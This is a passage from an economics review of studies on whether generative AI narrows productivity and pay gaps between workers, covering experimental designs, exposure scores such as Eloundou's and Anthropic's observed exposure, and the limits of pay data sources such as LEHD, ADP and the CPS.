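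Cruces and colleagues ran an experiment in Argentina in late 2025 with a newer model, GPT-4.1. They asked 1,174 adults to reply to an email from a boss about a business problem, using an attached report. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant. Without the assistant, people with more education scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than people with less. The assistant cut this gap by about three-quarters, to 0.139. It raised scores by 0.83 standard deviations among people with more education and by 1.24 among people with less.

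The remaining gap may reflect how people used the assistant. Both groups sent it about three messages on average, but the more educated group gave more detailed instructions. The less educated group was 10 percentage points more likely to paste in the AI's text unchanged. When everyone then answered questions about the task without AI, the gap was 0.20 standard deviations among people who had used the assistant or had access to it, and 0.30 among the others. The difference between these two gaps was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish that the narrowing lasts without access to the assistant.

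Closing an education gap is also different from narrowing the spread within an occupation. Most of the variation in scores was among people with similar education. If scores varied equally within the two education groups, completely closing the gap of 0.548 would have removed only about 7% of the total variance in scores without AI.

The studies' findings about gaps rest on different comparisons:

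| Study | AI tool | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | GPT-3 assistant | Average gains by skill and experience |
| Noy and Zhang | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Link between first and second grades |
| Peng and colleagues | GitHub Copilot | Average time saved by experience and other traits |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | GPT-4 | Average gains by initial performance |
| Cui and colleagues | Coding assistant | Average gains by experience |
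| Haslberger and colleagues | ChatGPT | CV of grades, and average gains by group |
| Ni and colleagues | Qwen assistant | Average changes by fifth of earlier ratings |
| Cruces and colleagues | GPT-4.1 assistant | Average scores of two education groups |

*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), a controlled experiment in education, reports that among people who all used AI, training and a structured way of working reduced the variance in performance without lowering the average. Some of the gap between workers may therefore come from differences in how well they use AI, which employers may be able to reduce.

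### Where AI widened the gaps

Cruces and colleagues also list studies in which stronger performers gained more from AI. Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser. Average revenue and profit did not change significantly, but businesses that had been doing well gained and those doing badly lost. Roldan found larger gains among more able participants in a university debating competition. Daniotti and colleagues studied data on more than 160,000 software developers and found that the gains went mainly to experienced ones. That result conflicts with the coding experiments, but it does not come from a randomized trial.

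The type of task may explain some of the disagreement. *AI and jobs*, a review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), concludes that novices tend to gain more on simple tasks, while the evidence on complex tasks is mixed. The review counts a task as complex if it scores high on at least three of four features: how much knowledge it requires, how unclear its goal is, how much it depends on other tasks and how much context it needs. More than 70% of the experiments reviewed used simple tasks, so a count of published results may overstate how much AI narrows gaps in ordinary jobs.

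Results from older AI systems may not carry over to newer ones. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* presents a model in which workers either do a task themselves or delegate it to a machine. As the machine improves, inequality can fall and then rise, or rise and then fall.

Suppose Ana produces 2 units on drafting and 6 on client work, for a total of 8, while Ben produces 8 on drafting and 4 on client work, for a total of 12. An AI that drafts at a level of 6 helps Ana but not Ben, so both produce 12. A better AI that drafts at a level of 8 raises Ana's total to 14 while Ben's stays at 12, so there is a gap again, with Ana ahead. An experiment with the weaker AI would have found that the gap closed completely.

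### Regression to the mean

Experiments that sort people by an earlier score can find narrowing where none has occurred. Suppose 100 writers do two tasks without AI. Half have a true level of 4 on a ten-point scale and the other half 7, and luck moves each grade up or down by one point with equal probability. On average, the first task produces 25 grades each of 3, 5, 6 and 8.

The 25 writers with a 3 all had bad luck, and their average rises to 4 on the second task. The 25 with an 8 all had good luck, and their average falls to 7. The gap between the two groups shrinks from 5 points to 3, but the overall spread is unchanged, because the second grades are again 25 each of 3, 5, 6 and 8. If the writers had received an AI tool between the tasks, a researcher comparing the two groups before and after would wrongly credit it with closing two-fifths of the gap.

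In Noy and Zhang's control group, 0.59 points of a one-point lead disappeared without ChatGPT, which gives an idea of how large this effect can be. With ChatGPT, 0.86 points disappeared, so the tool's own effect was 0.27 points, less than a third of what a study without a control group would have reported. Similarly, the gains of 43% and 17% among consultants are evidence of catching up only if they differ from the changes among equally ranked consultants without AI.

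Researchers can avoid the problem by not sorting people. Haslberger and colleagues compared the spread of grades in the two randomized groups on the same task, so luck in an earlier score could not affect the result.

### Ceilings on the grading scale

A grading scale with a maximum can also make differences look smaller than they are. Suppose three reports deserve grades of 4, 5 and 6 on a scale that ends at 7, and AI makes each report 50% better. Their true quality becomes 6, 7.5 and 9, so the relative gaps are unchanged and the CV stays at 0.16. But the graders can only record 6, 7 and 7, so the measured CV falls to 0.07.

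Cruces and colleagues checked whether a ceiling on scores could explain the narrowing. With AI, about 13% of the less educated group and 21% of the more educated group scored 9.75 or higher out of 10. A ceiling therefore can't explain most of the narrowing, though it may have hidden some of the more educated group's remaining lead. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, the average grade with ChatGPT was about 4.5 out of 7, so most people had room to improve. But writers who already had a 7 couldn't score any higher, which may partly explain why the best writers' grades stayed flat.

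The problem is likely to grow as AI improves and more answers reach the top of the scale. Researchers can set harder tasks, report how many scores are at the maximum and use outcomes without an upper limit, such as issues resolved per hour.

### Adoption, task assignment and pay

Experiments show what happens when researchers or employers give people a tool, often with instructions, but they are less informative about who would choose to use it. Even when Alibaba gave agents access, 17.9% never used the assistant and 6.2% used it in every chat. Agents with lower ratings and less experience used it more, which would strengthen any equalizing effect. In the UK sample, by contrast, 33% of professionals and managers used ChatGPT at least weekly, compared with 24% of other workers. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, ChatGPT use was not correlated with salary, experience or the grade on the first task.

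Giving people AI in an experiment can change whether they use it afterwards. Two months after Noy and Zhang's experiment, 42% of the people who had received ChatGPT had used it at work in the past week, compared with 27% of the control group. Some non-users said their employers did not allow ChatGPT, and others said it lacked the specific knowledge their jobs required.

Employers can also change which workers do which tasks. Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, points out that experiments hold the set of tasks fixed. They compare people doing the same work, so they provide little evidence about gaps between juniors and seniors, who usually do different tasks, or about cases where AI replaces a worker. Noy and Zhang give the example of advertising, where a firm might have either one senior manager direct the AI or ten junior staff write prompts and edit the results. An experiment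 on individual writers can't show which arrangement firms will choose.

These experiments also cannot show how employers adjust pay. The researchers themselves tied earnings to performance: Noy and Zhang paid most participants a bonus of $1 for each grade point, and Peng and colleagues paid programmers between $20 and $160 depending on their speed. Noy and Zhang note that most white-collar employers instead reward performance through promotion and the threat of dismissal. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied a real workplace but had no data on changes in wages. Estimating how much changes in output affect pay requires data from the wider labor market.

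## How is an occupation's exposure to AI measured, and how far is exposure from use?

Records of pay and employment rarely show which workers use AI, so most researchers sort occupations by an exposure score and compare the highest-scoring ones with the rest. They build the scores from the abilities an occupation requires, from ratings of its tasks, or from logs of what people do with chatbots. All three methods draw on O*NET, a US government database of the abilities and tasks each occupation involves.

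### Scores from abilities

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) start from human abilities such as written comprehension and manual dexterity. They give each ability an AI score, using crowdsourced judgments that link it to AI applications such as language modeling and image recognition. An occupation's exposure is the average of these scores, weighted by how much the occupation relies on each ability.

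Suppose written comprehension scores 0.9 and manual dexterity 0.1. An occupation that relies three times as heavily on comprehension as on dexterity has an exposure of (3 × 0.9 + 0.1)/4 = 0.7. This measure is based on ratings of abilities rather than individual tasks, so two occupations that need the same abilities get the same score even if AI could do the tasks of only one of them.

### Scores from tasks

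In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) had people and GPT-4 rate tasks by whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time they take without lowering quality. A task is directly exposed if the model could do this alone, and indirectly exposed if the model would need extra software built on it.

They combine the ratings in three ways. α counts only directly exposed tasks, while ζ counts all exposed tasks in full. Their default, β, gives indirectly exposed tasks half weight because someone must first invest in the extra software. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, with "core" tasks counting twice as much as supplemental ones.

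The table shows five tasks of an invented customer-support agent. The last two columns matter for a score based on observed use.

| Task | Weight | Exposure rating | Share of time | Use of the chatbot Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer routine tickets | 2 (core) | Direct | 40% | Does the task |
| Process refunds | 2 (core) | Indirect | 20% | Too little to count |
| Calm angry callers | 2 (core) | None | 20% | None |
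| Write fault reports | 1 | Direct | 10% | Helps the agent |
| Train new colleagues | 1 | None | 10% | Helps the agent |

The weights add up to 8, so the three scores are:

α = (2 + 1)/8 = 0.375

β = (2 + 0.5 × 2 + 1)/8 = 0.50

ζ = (2 + 2 + 1)/8 = 0.625

The weight on indirect exposure also matters for real occupations. Using human ratings, Eloundou and colleagues calculated an average α of 0.14, β of 0.30 and ζ of 0.46. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) describes a newer index, based on seven AI models' ratings of 18,796 pairs of occupations and tasks. It differs most from the 2023 scores in how much credit it gives for software that nobody has built yet, and no data can settle how much credit is right.

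Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their raters knew language models well but not most of the occupations. The ratings also reflect the AI of early 2023, so some tasks rated as unexposed may be exposed to current systems.

### Scores from observed use

Anthropic sorts conversations with its chatbot, Claude, by O*NET task and publishes each task's share of the total in the Anthropic Economic Index. The company also separates automation, where Claude does the task, from augmentation, where Claude helps the user do it.

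Massenkoff and McCrory use these data for a measure called *observed exposure*, which Anthropic published in 2026. They count a task if Eloundou and colleagues rated it as directly or indirectly exposed and Claude's logs contain enough work-related use for it. Fully automated tasks get a weight of 1 and augmented tasks 0.5. An occupation's score is the time-weighted average of these values across all its tasks.

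The support agent's score is 0.40 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.45. Training new colleagues adds nothing, even though agents use Claude for it, because Eloundou's raters marked it as unexposed. Without that filter, the score would be 0.50.

Observed exposure is often far below theoretical exposure. In computing and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but observed use of Claude covers only 33%. Another Anthropic report also accounts for how often Claude succeeds at each task.

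### Why two scores may not be independent checks

If the 2023 raters wrongly marked a task as unexposed, that task adds nothing to either β or observed exposure. Meng and Chen therefore warn, in the paper that replaced their preprint, that observed exposure is not an independent measure. Getting the same result with both scores does not establish that the result is independent of the choice of score. Meng and Chen add that β gives half weight to tasks that need extra software, whereas observed exposure gives half weight to tasks in which AI assists a person.

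The filter excludes only about 3% of Claude use overall, though it could matter more for particular occupations. More broadly, different scores may all be measuring desk work. Rai argues in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* that Felten's and Eloundou's scores largely relabel the cognitive content of jobs. If so, scores built by different methods could share the same error.

### When AI raters disagree

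In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) tested how much an exposure score depends on the AI model that rates the tasks. They combined 44 work activities with 25 groups of British occupations and had nine models from three companies rate all 1,100 combinations. The models judged how likely it was that AI could cut the time an activity takes by at least 25%.

The models' rankings of work by exposure were mostly similar, with rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.92, but their scores differed widely. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model. A study that used that cutoff to define its exposed group could therefore include almost nobody or more than a third of the workforce. Defining the group by rank, such as the top fifth of occupations, avoids most of this problem.

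Henseke and colleagues also examined the weight of one half given to indirect exposure. Workers' reports of AI use implied a lower weight for most of the models, often around a third, but changing the weight barely affected how well the index predicted use.

The choice of model had little effect on Henseke and colleagues' analysis of pay but a large one on their analysis of new job ads. With each of the nine models' scores, ads in more exposed occupations fell relative to others after 2022. With a control for remote work, seven models' scores gave a significant increase and two gave a small decrease. A researcher using only one model could therefore have reported a clear increase or no relationship.

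### What errors in the score do to an estimate

Random errors in a score shrink the estimated effect toward zero, which statisticians call *attenuation*. Suppose the score is X = X* + u, where X* is true exposure and u is an error unrelated to anything else. In a simple regression, the estimate is on average:

estimated effect = true effect × λ, where λ = Var(X*) / [Var(X*) + Var(u)]

The *reliability*, λ, of an exposure score is the share of its variation that reflects true exposure. Henseke and colleagues estimate it at 0.75 for one model's task ratings and 0.96 for the average of all nine models' ratings. If the true effect on the coefficient of variation (CV) were −0.08, a reliability of 0.75 would give an estimate of −0.06, and 0.96 would give −0.077. But these reliability figures reflect only disagreement among the models. If all nine overrate the same tasks, the shared error is mistaken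 for true exposure, and averaging cannot remove it.

Control variables make attenuation worse, because they remove some of the true variation in exposure but none of the random error. If they explain a share R² of the variation in the score, its reliability falls from λ to (λ − R²)/(1 − R²). Across British occupations, exposure and remote work have a correlation of 0.82, so controlling for remote work alone gives an R² of about 0.67. If the occupational scores had a reliability of 0.75, about 24% of their remaining variation would reflect true exposure. This may be why the results for job ads varied so much between models.

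Errors that correlate with education or pay are worse than random ones, because they can make AI appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose AI has no effect on pay, but the CV of pay in graduate occupations has fallen by 0.05 for other reasons. With correct scores, graduate occupations would make up 60% of the exposed group and 50% of the comparison group, and a difference-in-differences (DiD) would show a false effect of −0.005. If raters overstate the exposure of graduate work so that the shares become 80% and 30%, the false effect grows to −0.025.

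How an exposure score is built can change which occupations count as exposed. *Who Counts as Exposed?* reports that giving raters more context shifted measured exposure toward higher-paid occupations, and that calibrating the scores to one platform's users shifted it even more.

Controlling for education is only a partial solution. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, estimated the relative decline in young workers' employment in the most exposed US occupations. Their estimate halved, from 0.18 to 0.09, when they controlled for each occupation's share of college graduates. They treat the two figures as a range because AI may affect graduates by replacing knowledge taught in college, in which case the control removes part of the real effect.

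### How many exposed workers use AI

In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) compared exposure scores with a survey of US workers. In four waves from August 2025 to May 2026, they showed workers up to ten important tasks for their occupation and asked which of these they did and which they regularly used AI for. By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI in their jobs.

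Across occupations, α explained about 5% of the variation in adoption, β 40%, ζ 50% and the Felten score 53%. In *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026), scores based on AI's benchmark results also predicted adoption better than scores focused on language models. *Beyond Exposure* (Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues, 2026) found a wider gap between exposure and adoption in German data. Exposure alone explained 14% of the differences in adoption between occupations, while an index that also included workers' productivity relative to pay and the cost of using AI explained almost 60%.

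Clerical occupations tend to have high exposure but low adoption. About 30% of customer service representatives reported using AI, compared with the 61% predicted from their ζ score. For data entry keyers, the figures were 27% and 56%. Bick and colleagues suggest that these workers may have fewer technical skills or face restrictions on confidential data.

Massenkoff and McCrory nevertheless rank customer service representatives second on observed exposure and put data entry keyers' coverage at 67%. These findings are compatible, because a company can automate part of the work by connecting Claude to its own software, without its staff using a chatbot.

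Adoption also varies within occupations, with some people using AI for many of their tasks while colleagues who do the same work use it for none. A worker's occupation explains less than a fifth of the variation in who uses AI, and no task in the survey had an adoption rate above 70%.

### What a coefficient on exposure means

A coefficient on exposure therefore describes the average effect of working in an exposed occupation, including on people who do not use AI. To estimate the average gain per user, a researcher can divide by the difference in adoption. About 30% of customer service representatives use AI, compared with about 15% of stockers and order fillers, whose work resembles that of the parcel packers in the earlier example. If AI raised the agents' average output by 3% relative to the packers', the gain per user would be:

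3% / (0.30 − 0.15) = 20%

Besides parallel trends, this calculation assumes that nobody used AI in the earlier period, that users in both occupations gain the same percentage on average, and that AI affects only the people who use it. The last assumption fails if the employer automates some tickets or stops hiring beginners. The result is also sensitive to errors in the adoption figures. If the true rates were 45% and 20%, the gain per user would be 12%.

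The same division does not work for measures of spread. In the earlier example, AI added 4 units to the daily output of three workers who produced 6, 10 and 14. Suppose each worker now represents a group of the same size. The table shows the results when only a random share of each group uses AI.

| Share using AI | Mean | Variance | CV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0 | 10.7 | 0.327 |
| 30% | 11.2 | 14.0 | 0.334 |
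| 50% | 12.0 | 14.7 | 0.319 |
| 100% | 14.0 | 10.7 | 0.233 |

When only some workers use AI, users and non-users of equal skill differ by 4 units. At 30% adoption, about the rate among customer service representatives, this gap more than offsets the narrowing, so the coefficient of variation rises. It falls below its original level only once adoption passes about 42%. A difference-in-differences estimate could therefore show the spread widening even if universal use of AI would narrow it.

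At 50% adoption, the CV has fallen by about 0.0075. Dividing by 0.5 gives a predicted fall of 0.015 at full adoption, but the actual fall would be 0.093.

A better method is to scale the averages used to calculate the CV. At 50% adoption, mean output has risen by 2 and the mean of squared output by 48, from 110.7 to 158.7. Dividing both increases by 0.5 gives the increases at full adoption, 4 and 96. The mean would be 14 and the variance 206.7 − 14² = 10.7, which gives the correct CV of 0.233. This method requires parallel trends in both averages. It works here because adoption is unrelated to skill, but it can give the wrong answer if stronger workers adopt AI more often.

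### Measuring adoption directly

Worker surveys cover both users and non-users of AI and can record their occupations. But people may not notice AI built into other software, so Bick and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links large adoption surveys to administrative records to study use and labor market outcomes together.

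Employer surveys can hide large differences in how much firms use AI. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that adoption was widespread but shallow at most firms, which focused on AI subscriptions. A yes-or-no question would group a firm that had a few subscriptions with one that had rebuilt its call center around AI.

Other researchers infer adoption from job ads, for example by counting a firm as an adopter once it advertises for staff to integrate AI into its operations. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) combines an exposure score from OpenAI with an adoption measure from Lightcast, a company that collects job ads. Ads are dated and available for many firms, but they can miss firms that only buy AI subscriptions. Employers may also advertise jobs they never fill.

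Usage logs record what people do with AI, but they omit non-users and usually do not identify the user's occupation. A task's share of chats also depends on how many people do the task and how many chats it takes. Suppose 40% of people who edit use AI for editing, and 40% of people who budget use it for budgeting. If five times as many people edit as budget, and editing takes twice as many chats per user, editing will generate ten times as many chats despite equal adoption.

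Sorting chats into tasks causes further errors. Bick and colleagues note that more than 15% of the ChatGPT chats in OpenAI's data are classified as editing written material, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that task. A lawyer who asks for edits to a contract is drafting a legal document, but the chat may not show this. Task shares from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft logs correlate with one another at only 0.08 to 0.38.

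### Firms choose whether to adopt

Even perfect adoption data would leave the problem of selection. A company that buys AI tools may introduce standard pay bands at the same time, and researchers comparing it with other companies would then attribute the narrower spread of pay to AI. In their study of young workers, Brynjolfsson and colleagues call comparisons between adopting and non-adopting firms promising but, citing Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), list four difficulties: firms choose to adopt, researchers measure adoption poorly, firms may change their hiring in anticipation, and adoption by some firms can affect others through the wider market.

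Exposure scores avoid part of the selection problem, because a firm's decision to buy AI does not change the scores of its occupations. But the scores must not depend on adoption. Henseke and colleagues point out that recent AI models learned from text describing how people already use AI, so they may rate a task as exposed because adoption is high. The 2023 ratings are less open to this problem but reflect older technology.

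A researcher can also use an early exposure score to predict adoption and then scale the results as above. This reduces the influence of individual firms' choices, but exposed occupations still differ from others in education, pay and remote work. Comparing tasks within the same firm could partly address these differences.

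## What records of output and pay would the test need?

Comparing workers who do the same task in the same firm requires records that most employers keep separately. The ticketing system records output, the payroll system records pay, and the AI supplier's logs record workers' use of AI. Chen and Meng call for task-level data but do not specify what each record should contain.

### The ideal dataset

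Each row would describe one finished piece of work by one person. The invented rows below show two support agents at a company, F3, that introduced an AI assistant in June 2024.

| Worker | Employer | Task | Date | Difficulty (1–5) | Minutes | Quality (1–5) | AI available | AI used | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | F3 | Refund ticket | Mar 4, 2024 | 2 | 16 | 3 | No | No | $22 |
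| 42 | F3 | Refund ticket | Mar 4, 2024 | 2 | 8 | 5 | No | No | $27 |
| 17 | F3 | Refund ticket | Sep 9, 2024 | 2 | 10 | 4 | Yes | Yes | $22 |
| 42 | F3 | Refund ticket | Sep 9, 2024 | 2 | 7 | 5 | Yes | No | $27 |

Agent 17 gets much closer to agent 42 in speed and quality, but neither agent's pay changes. A real study would need hundreds of rows for each agent, and rows for agents who left or joined during the study period.

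Ratings of a ticket's difficulty have to rely on information available before the work starts, such as the customer's first message. If someone rates the ticket afterward, one that AI made quick will look easy. The records need separate columns for speed and quality because an agent can close tickets faster by giving worse answers. They also need separate columns for access to AI and use of it, since the employer decides who has the tool and the agent decides whether to open it. Pay records should list base pay, bonuses and hours separately.

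The dataset should cover the whole job, including tasks nobody uses AI for. In the Danish surveys by Humlum and Vestergaard, 85% of chatbot users said they spent the saved time on other job tasks. If agent 42 uses that time to train new colleagues, a dataset limited to tickets will leave out the gain and understate the gap between the two agents.

### How long to follow each worker

Averaging out daily ups and downs takes fairly few days. For the three workers in the earlier example, averaging each worker's output over n days gives a variance across workers of 10.7 + 9/n, where 10.7 is the variance of their long-run averages. Daily ups and downs therefore add 1.8, or 17%, to the variance with five days of records and 0.45, or 4%, with 20 days.

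A month of records would therefore average out most of the daily noise. But the mix of tickets changes with the seasons, so the window before AI access should cover a full year. The window after access should be at least as long, and the first few months need separate analysis because people are still learning to use the tool.

Pay records need to cover a longer period than output records. Suppose a company introduces AI in March 2024 and sets salaries each January based on performance in the previous calendar year. The salaries set in January 2025 reflect ten months of work with AI. The first salaries to reflect a full year of work with AI are set in January 2026, 22 months after the rollout.

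Even then, pay may adjust slowly because employers are reluctant to cut salaries. Suppose one agent earns $60,000 and another $50,000, and their employer decides that the first should now earn only 10% more than the second. If the employer freezes the higher salary and raises the lower one by 3% a year, the gap takes three years to shrink to about 10%. A study of pay should therefore cover about three annual pay rounds before AI access and at least three after it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay trends between US workers more and less exposed to AI, and they mention slow wage adjustment as one possible explanation.

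Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, expect pay for new positions to respond to market conditions faster than pay across all existing jobs. Starting pay may therefore show a change in pay differences earlier, but only among new hires.

### Records of output

*Support tickets* come closest to the ideal. Ticketing systems usually record the agent, the opening and closing times, the text of the conversation and often a customer rating. They do not record pay, and few measure difficulty reliably. Time per chat is hard to interpret when agents handle several chats at once, as the Alibaba agents did.

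AI can change which tickets reach human agents. Suppose a strong agent needs 4 minutes for an easy ticket and 10 for a hard one, while a weak agent needs 5 and 20. If 80% of tickets are easy, the strong agent closes 11.5 an hour and the weak agent 7.5, a ratio of 1.54. The company then adds a chatbot that answers three-quarters of the easy tickets by itself, leaving agents equal numbers of easy and hard ones. The strong agent now closes 8.6 an hour and the weak agent 4.8, a ratio of 1.79. The measured gap has widened even though neither agent has become faster or slower at either kind of ticket. Comparing tickets of equal difficulty removes this problem.

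*Code repositories* record who changed which lines of software and when, often over many years. Public repositories omit most commercial work, and no repository records pay or hours. The usual measures of output, such as lines of code or number of changes, also become less reliable once AI writes code. A developer may submit 300 lines where 100 would do, or split one change into five. If weaker developers submit more AI-written code and senior colleagues spend their time repairing it, a count of submissions will show the output gap narrowing when it has not. A better measure would count changes that passed review and remained in the software months later, weighted by difficulty, and would also record time spent reviewing other people's code.

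*Freelance platforms* record both a piece of work and its price, which few other sources do. They also record bids, client ratings and each freelancer's history, but often not the hours spent on fixed-price jobs or any work done off the platform. Ratings are a weak measure of quality where almost everyone gets five stars.

AI also affects who wins jobs on these platforms. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found that before tools like ChatGPT, employers on Freelancer.com were willing to pay more for freelancers who tailored their applications to the job, but afterward they were not. In their simulation where written applications carry no information about ability, the top fifth of workers by ability are hired 19% less often and the bottom fifth 14% more often. A researcher who sees prices only for completed jobs would therefore be comparing different groups of people before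 and after AI.

*Documents scored by raters* can measure quality in work that has no natural count, such as legal memos or press releases. Employers rarely collect such scores, so a researcher usually has to gather the documents and pay for the grading. The raters should not know who used AI or when each document was written. They should grade old and new documents in one shuffled batch, so that a gradual change in their standards isn't mistaken for a change in quality.

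Even raters who do not know which reports were written with AI may misjudge them, because AI gives weak reports fluent prose. A rater who used to treat clumsy writing as a sign of poor reasoning may now miss the poor reasoning. Grades would then converge more than the usefulness of the reports does. Scoring accuracy and style separately helps, as does checking the facts in a sample of reports.

### Records of pay

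Pay data cover far more people than output data, but sources of pay data differ in whether they record occupation and in what they count as pay.

| Source | Occupation | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Current Population Survey (US households) | Yes | Hourly or weekly pay, reported twice, a year apart |
| LEHD (US employer records) | No | Total quarterly earnings |
| ADP sample (US payrolls) | Yes, but job titles are missing for about 30% | Annual base pay |
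| Danish register | Yes | Monthly earnings, with hours |
| Revelio (online profiles) | Yes | Estimated starting pay, and advertised pay |
| Job ads | Usually inferred from the job title | Pay offered, often as a range |

The Danish register is the strongest of these for the test. It covers all jobs in the country from 2008 onward but does not measure what each worker produces. Humlum and Vestergaard linked it to surveys on AI use. Their late-2024 survey has responses from 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, an average of fewer than four per workplace, which is too few to compare the spread of pay among users and non-users within one workplace. The surveys also cover only 11 highly exposed occupations, so a comparison with less exposed work would have to rely on exposure scores.

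Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied young workers using records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. Their main sample includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month from January 2021 to June 2026. It overrepresents large firms. The researchers filled in some missing occupations from the same worker's other records.

ADP's pay measure omits bonuses, overtime, commissions, shares and tips, which seriously limits its use in a study of spread. Suppose two salespeople each have a base salary of $60,000, but one earns $10,000 in commissions and the other earns $50,000. If AI helps the weaker one catch up, their total pay will converge, but their base pay will be equal both before and after.

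### US linked employer records lack occupation

Chen and Meng propose measuring pay ratios within occupations with the Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics (LEHD) data, which link US workers to their employers. The LEHD files cannot support this on their own because neither the job records nor the worker records include occupation. The job records, described in the Census Bureau's official guide, *Employment History Files*, contain identifiers for the worker and employer, quarterly earnings, dates and flags for estimated values, but not hours. The worker records, described in the Bureau's *Individual Characteristics Files*, add sex, age, place of birth, race, ethnicity and education.

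The gap starts with the reports that employers send to state unemployment insurance offices, which the Census Bureau uses to build the job files. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Records Program Technical Notes*, some states also collect occupation or hours. Some of them record standard occupation codes and others record job titles, so the occupation information is not comparable across states.

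LEHD also doesn't record hours, so it cannot be used to separate low hourly pay from part-time work. Two agents who earn $25 an hour but work 40 and 20 hours a week would have quarterly earnings of $13,000 and $6,500. If AI led the company to offer everyone the same hours, earnings would converge with no change in hourly pay.

LEHD does cover most US employees, and its earnings generally include bonuses, commissions and piecework pay, which the ADP sample omits. Only about 1.5% of jobs are missing, and the Census Bureau estimates records for some of these. Researchers can use LEHD to study pay gaps between and within employers, which Chen and Meng also propose. But the employer identifier is a state tax number, which may cover several workplaces. For multi-site employers outside Minnesota, the Census Bureau estimates where each person works from the sites' sizes and distances from the person's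 home.

Researchers can also use exposure by industry. In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) follows young workers' employment and earnings in industry-state combinations with more and less exposure. This design cannot show whether pay differences narrowed within an occupation, because workers in the same industry have different occupations, such as the programmers, salespeople and cleaners at a software company. A researcher with approved access could instead link LEHD to a survey that asks for occupation. The linked sample would be much smaller, and if the survey recorded occupation only once, that record could soon be out of date.

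Chen and Meng's other suggestion, the French DADS records, fits the test better because these do include occupation and hours.

### How estimated and advertised pay create false spread

Revelio, a company that assembles data from online résumés and professional profiles, does not observe most people's salaries. Azar and colleagues explain that it estimates starting pay by combining data from job ads, salary-sharing websites, visa applications and the Current Population Survey with each position's employer, job title, location, seniority and tenure.

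Such estimates can work well for averages, which Azar and colleagues study, but they are much less suitable for measuring spread. A model that uses only those characteristics assigns the same pay to two people who share all of them, even if their real salaries are very different.

Suppose the variance of log pay in an occupation is 0.10, of which 0.06 lies between groups with different characteristics and 0.04 lies among people with identical characteristics. If AI halves the second part, the true variance falls by 20%, to 0.08, but the variance of the estimates stays at 0.06. The estimates therefore do not show the narrowing that the theory predicts. Their variance could also rise or fall because the company changed its model or added a data source.

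Azar and colleagues also directly use the pay that employers state in job ads. This avoids the problem with the model, but the pay offered in an ad can differ from the pay workers receive. Chen and Meng suggest using the width of advertised pay ranges as an outcome. Suppose an employer advertises $60,000 to $80,000 and hires five people at $70,000. The next year, it advertises $50,000 to $100,000 to attract both juniors and seniors, and again hires five people at $70,000. The advertised range is more than twice as wide, but everyone hired still earns the same. Pay transparency laws can also change which employers state a range and how wide they make it.

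Taking the midpoint of each range causes the opposite problem, because it removes all the variation within an ad and leaves mostly differences between employers, places and levels of seniority. AI may also make an ad a less reliable sign that an employer intends to hire. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research by Wiles and Horton (2025) in which AI leads employers to post more jobs, with less intention of filling them.

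### Changes to the Current Population Survey

The Current Population Survey (CPS), the main monthly survey of US households, records occupation, hours and pay for a cross-section of workers. People are in the survey for four months, out for eight and then in for another four. They report earnings only in the fourth and eighth interviews, so the survey has at most two earnings reports for each worker, a year apart.

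The public files hide the highest earnings to protect privacy, a practice called *top-coding*, and the method changed just after ChatGPT's release. The old rule capped recorded weekly pay at a fixed $2,884.61, or about $150,000 a year. This limit dates from 1998, according to processing code from the Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank. As pay rises with inflation, more people reach a fixed limit. In the related American Time Use Survey, the share of earners at the limit grew from 1.5% in 2003 to 8.2% in 2023, according to the forum discussion *Topcoding of earnings in ATUS*. In a well-paid occupation, this alone makes pay look more equal each year.

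The new method replaces the pay of the top 3% of earners each month with their weighted average. The Census Bureau's *Changes to 2023 CPS Public Use Microdata Files* (2022) attributes the stricter privacy rules to a 2020 study, which found that people in some areas could be identified.

The switch can make pay differences appear to widen sharply when they haven't. Suppose eight of ten lawyers earn $2,000 a week and two earn $4,000, so the true coefficient of variation (CV) is 0.33. The old rule records the top two at $2,884.61, which gives a CV of 0.16. Now suppose the national top 3% starts at $3,800 and averages $5,000. The new rule records both lawyers at $5,000, which gives a CV of 0.46. The measured spread nearly triples even though nobody's pay has changed. Since AI-exposed occupations tend to be better paid, this false widening could show up as an effect of AI in a difference-in-differences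 (DiD) estimate.

The timing makes the problem worse, because an event study could show two jumps in the spread of pay soon after ChatGPT's release, both caused by the new rules. IPUMS's *Topcoding of Usual Hourly Earnings*, published by a project that prepares survey data for researchers, explains that the rules first affected earnings in April 2023. For a year they applied only to people in their fourth interview, and from April 2024 they applied to everyone.

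The old limit distorted hourly pay in another way because it depended on hours worked. From 2003, it was $72.13 an hour for someone working 40 hours a week and $57.70 for someone working 50. If both earned $70 an hour, the data could show $70 for the first and $57.70 for the second.

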